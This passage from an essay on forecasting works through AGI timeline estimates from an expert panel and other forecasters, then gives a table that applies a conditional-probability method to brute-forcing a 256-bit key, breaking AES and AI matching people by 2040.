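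The dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, so they look earlier than the panel's overall view. Multiplying by the panel's 80% probability that it does gives an overall probability of about 20% by 2039 (0.80 × 0.25) and 40% by 2050 (0.80 × 0.50). The overall probability passes 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

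Some evidence suggests that the panel was too cautious. It also forecast the length of the longest software task that an AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Its groups' median answers were between three and four hours, but the research organisation METR had already measured three hours and six minutes before the survey closed. The survey also came before the autumn's proofs.

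Other forecasters expect AI to arrive sooner. Sentinel, a group that forecasts global risks, gave a median of 2039 for AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, assuming no catastrophe or deliberate slowdown. That is a higher bar than the panel's. Such dates can shift quickly. FutureSearch notes that the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and then earlier again in early 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* warns that people who are good at forecasting current events may not be good at forecasting something new and decades away.

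### Three forecasts worked through

Ord and colleagues' formula applies to a physical limit, an unproved belief about a cipher and a dispute about AI. The numbers below are unmeasured illustrations, and readers who disagree with them can use their own.

| Event | Argument against it | Chance the argument is sound | Chance of the event if it is sound | Chance of the event if it is not | Forecast |
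|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone finds a random 256-bit key by brute force by 2100 | Nobody can try enough keys | 99.99% | 2 × 10^-47 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |
| Someone breaks the same cipher by any method by 2100 | No practical shortcut exists | 60% | 0 | 50% | 20% |
| AI matches people at all cognitive work by 2040 | Present methods will stall before then | 60% | 10% | 50% | 26% |

If all the world's Bitcoin miners spent the next 74 years guessing a single 256-bit key by brute force, they would try about 2 × 10^30 of the 10^77 possible keys, so their chance of finding it would be 2 × 10^-47. Machines a trillion times faster would raise the chance only to 2 × 10^-35.

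The forecast of one in a billion is far higher, and it comes entirely from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Physics alone doesn't justify the 99.99%, because no known law forbids a reversible search. Most of the confidence comes from the amount of hardware required. Even with Grover's algorithm, finishing within a century would take far more machines than anyone could build, and an unexpected discovery about heat would not make it possible to build that many.

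If the argument did fail, someone would still have to build the machine by 2100 and use it for this purpose, even though stealing the key would be much easier. One in 100,000 may be too high. A forecaster could defend one in a trillion for the whole event, but 0.1% would be much too high.

**The same cipher by any method.** The forecaster first has to define "broken". Cryptographers use the word for any attack that beats brute force. By that standard, AES with a 256-bit key was broken in 2011, when researchers found an attack that takes about 2^254.4 steps, which is still too many for anyone to carry out. The forecast in the table covers attacks that recover a random key in practice, and it excludes stealing the key or tricking its owner.

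The limits on energy and computing speed don't bear on this forecast, because a shortcut would avoid the brute-force search. No lower bound rules out a shortcut. The evidence against one is that cryptographers have attacked AES for more than 25 years without finding a practical method. DES also held up well, since brute force remained the main threat to it. But RC4, which once protected much of the web's traffic, had such serious flaws that browser makers had dropped it by 2016.

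A forecaster can also reach 20% by supposing that a practical break has a 0.3% chance of appearing each year, since 1 − 0.997^74 is about 0.20. With 0.1% a year the result is 7%, and with 1% a year it is 52%. We can't tell from AES's record which of these rates is right, because even at 1% a year the cipher would have had a 78% chance of surviving its first 25 years. AI might raise the rate if it becomes as good at attacking ciphers as it has become at proving theorems. It might also help cryptographers prove that some kinds of attack cannot work.

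Nobody has shown that physics or mathematics rules out AI that can do all cognitive work. The strongest argument against its arrival by 2040 is that present methods will stall, either because of their cost, as Dettmers expects within a year or two, or because they learn too slowly. If they stall, the estimate is 10%, because researchers might still find a replacement in time. If they don't, the estimate is 50%, because progress could still be held up by delays in power supply, deliberate slowdowns or tasks that prove unexpectedly hard.

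The panel's answers imply about 20% by 2039, which is a useful check. A forecaster might go higher because the panel answered before the autumn of 2026 and had previously underestimated AI. But "all cognitive work" is stricter than the panel's 90% of tasks, and the last few tasks could take a long time to automate, as they have for driverless taxis. Solving the Riemann hypothesis shows that AI can do some of the hardest work people do, but it is much weaker evidence that AI can manage a school or run a lawsuit from start to finish.

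Changing the first number in this row has a modest effect. A forecaster who is 90% sure that present methods will stall gets 14%, and one who is 30% sure gets 38%.
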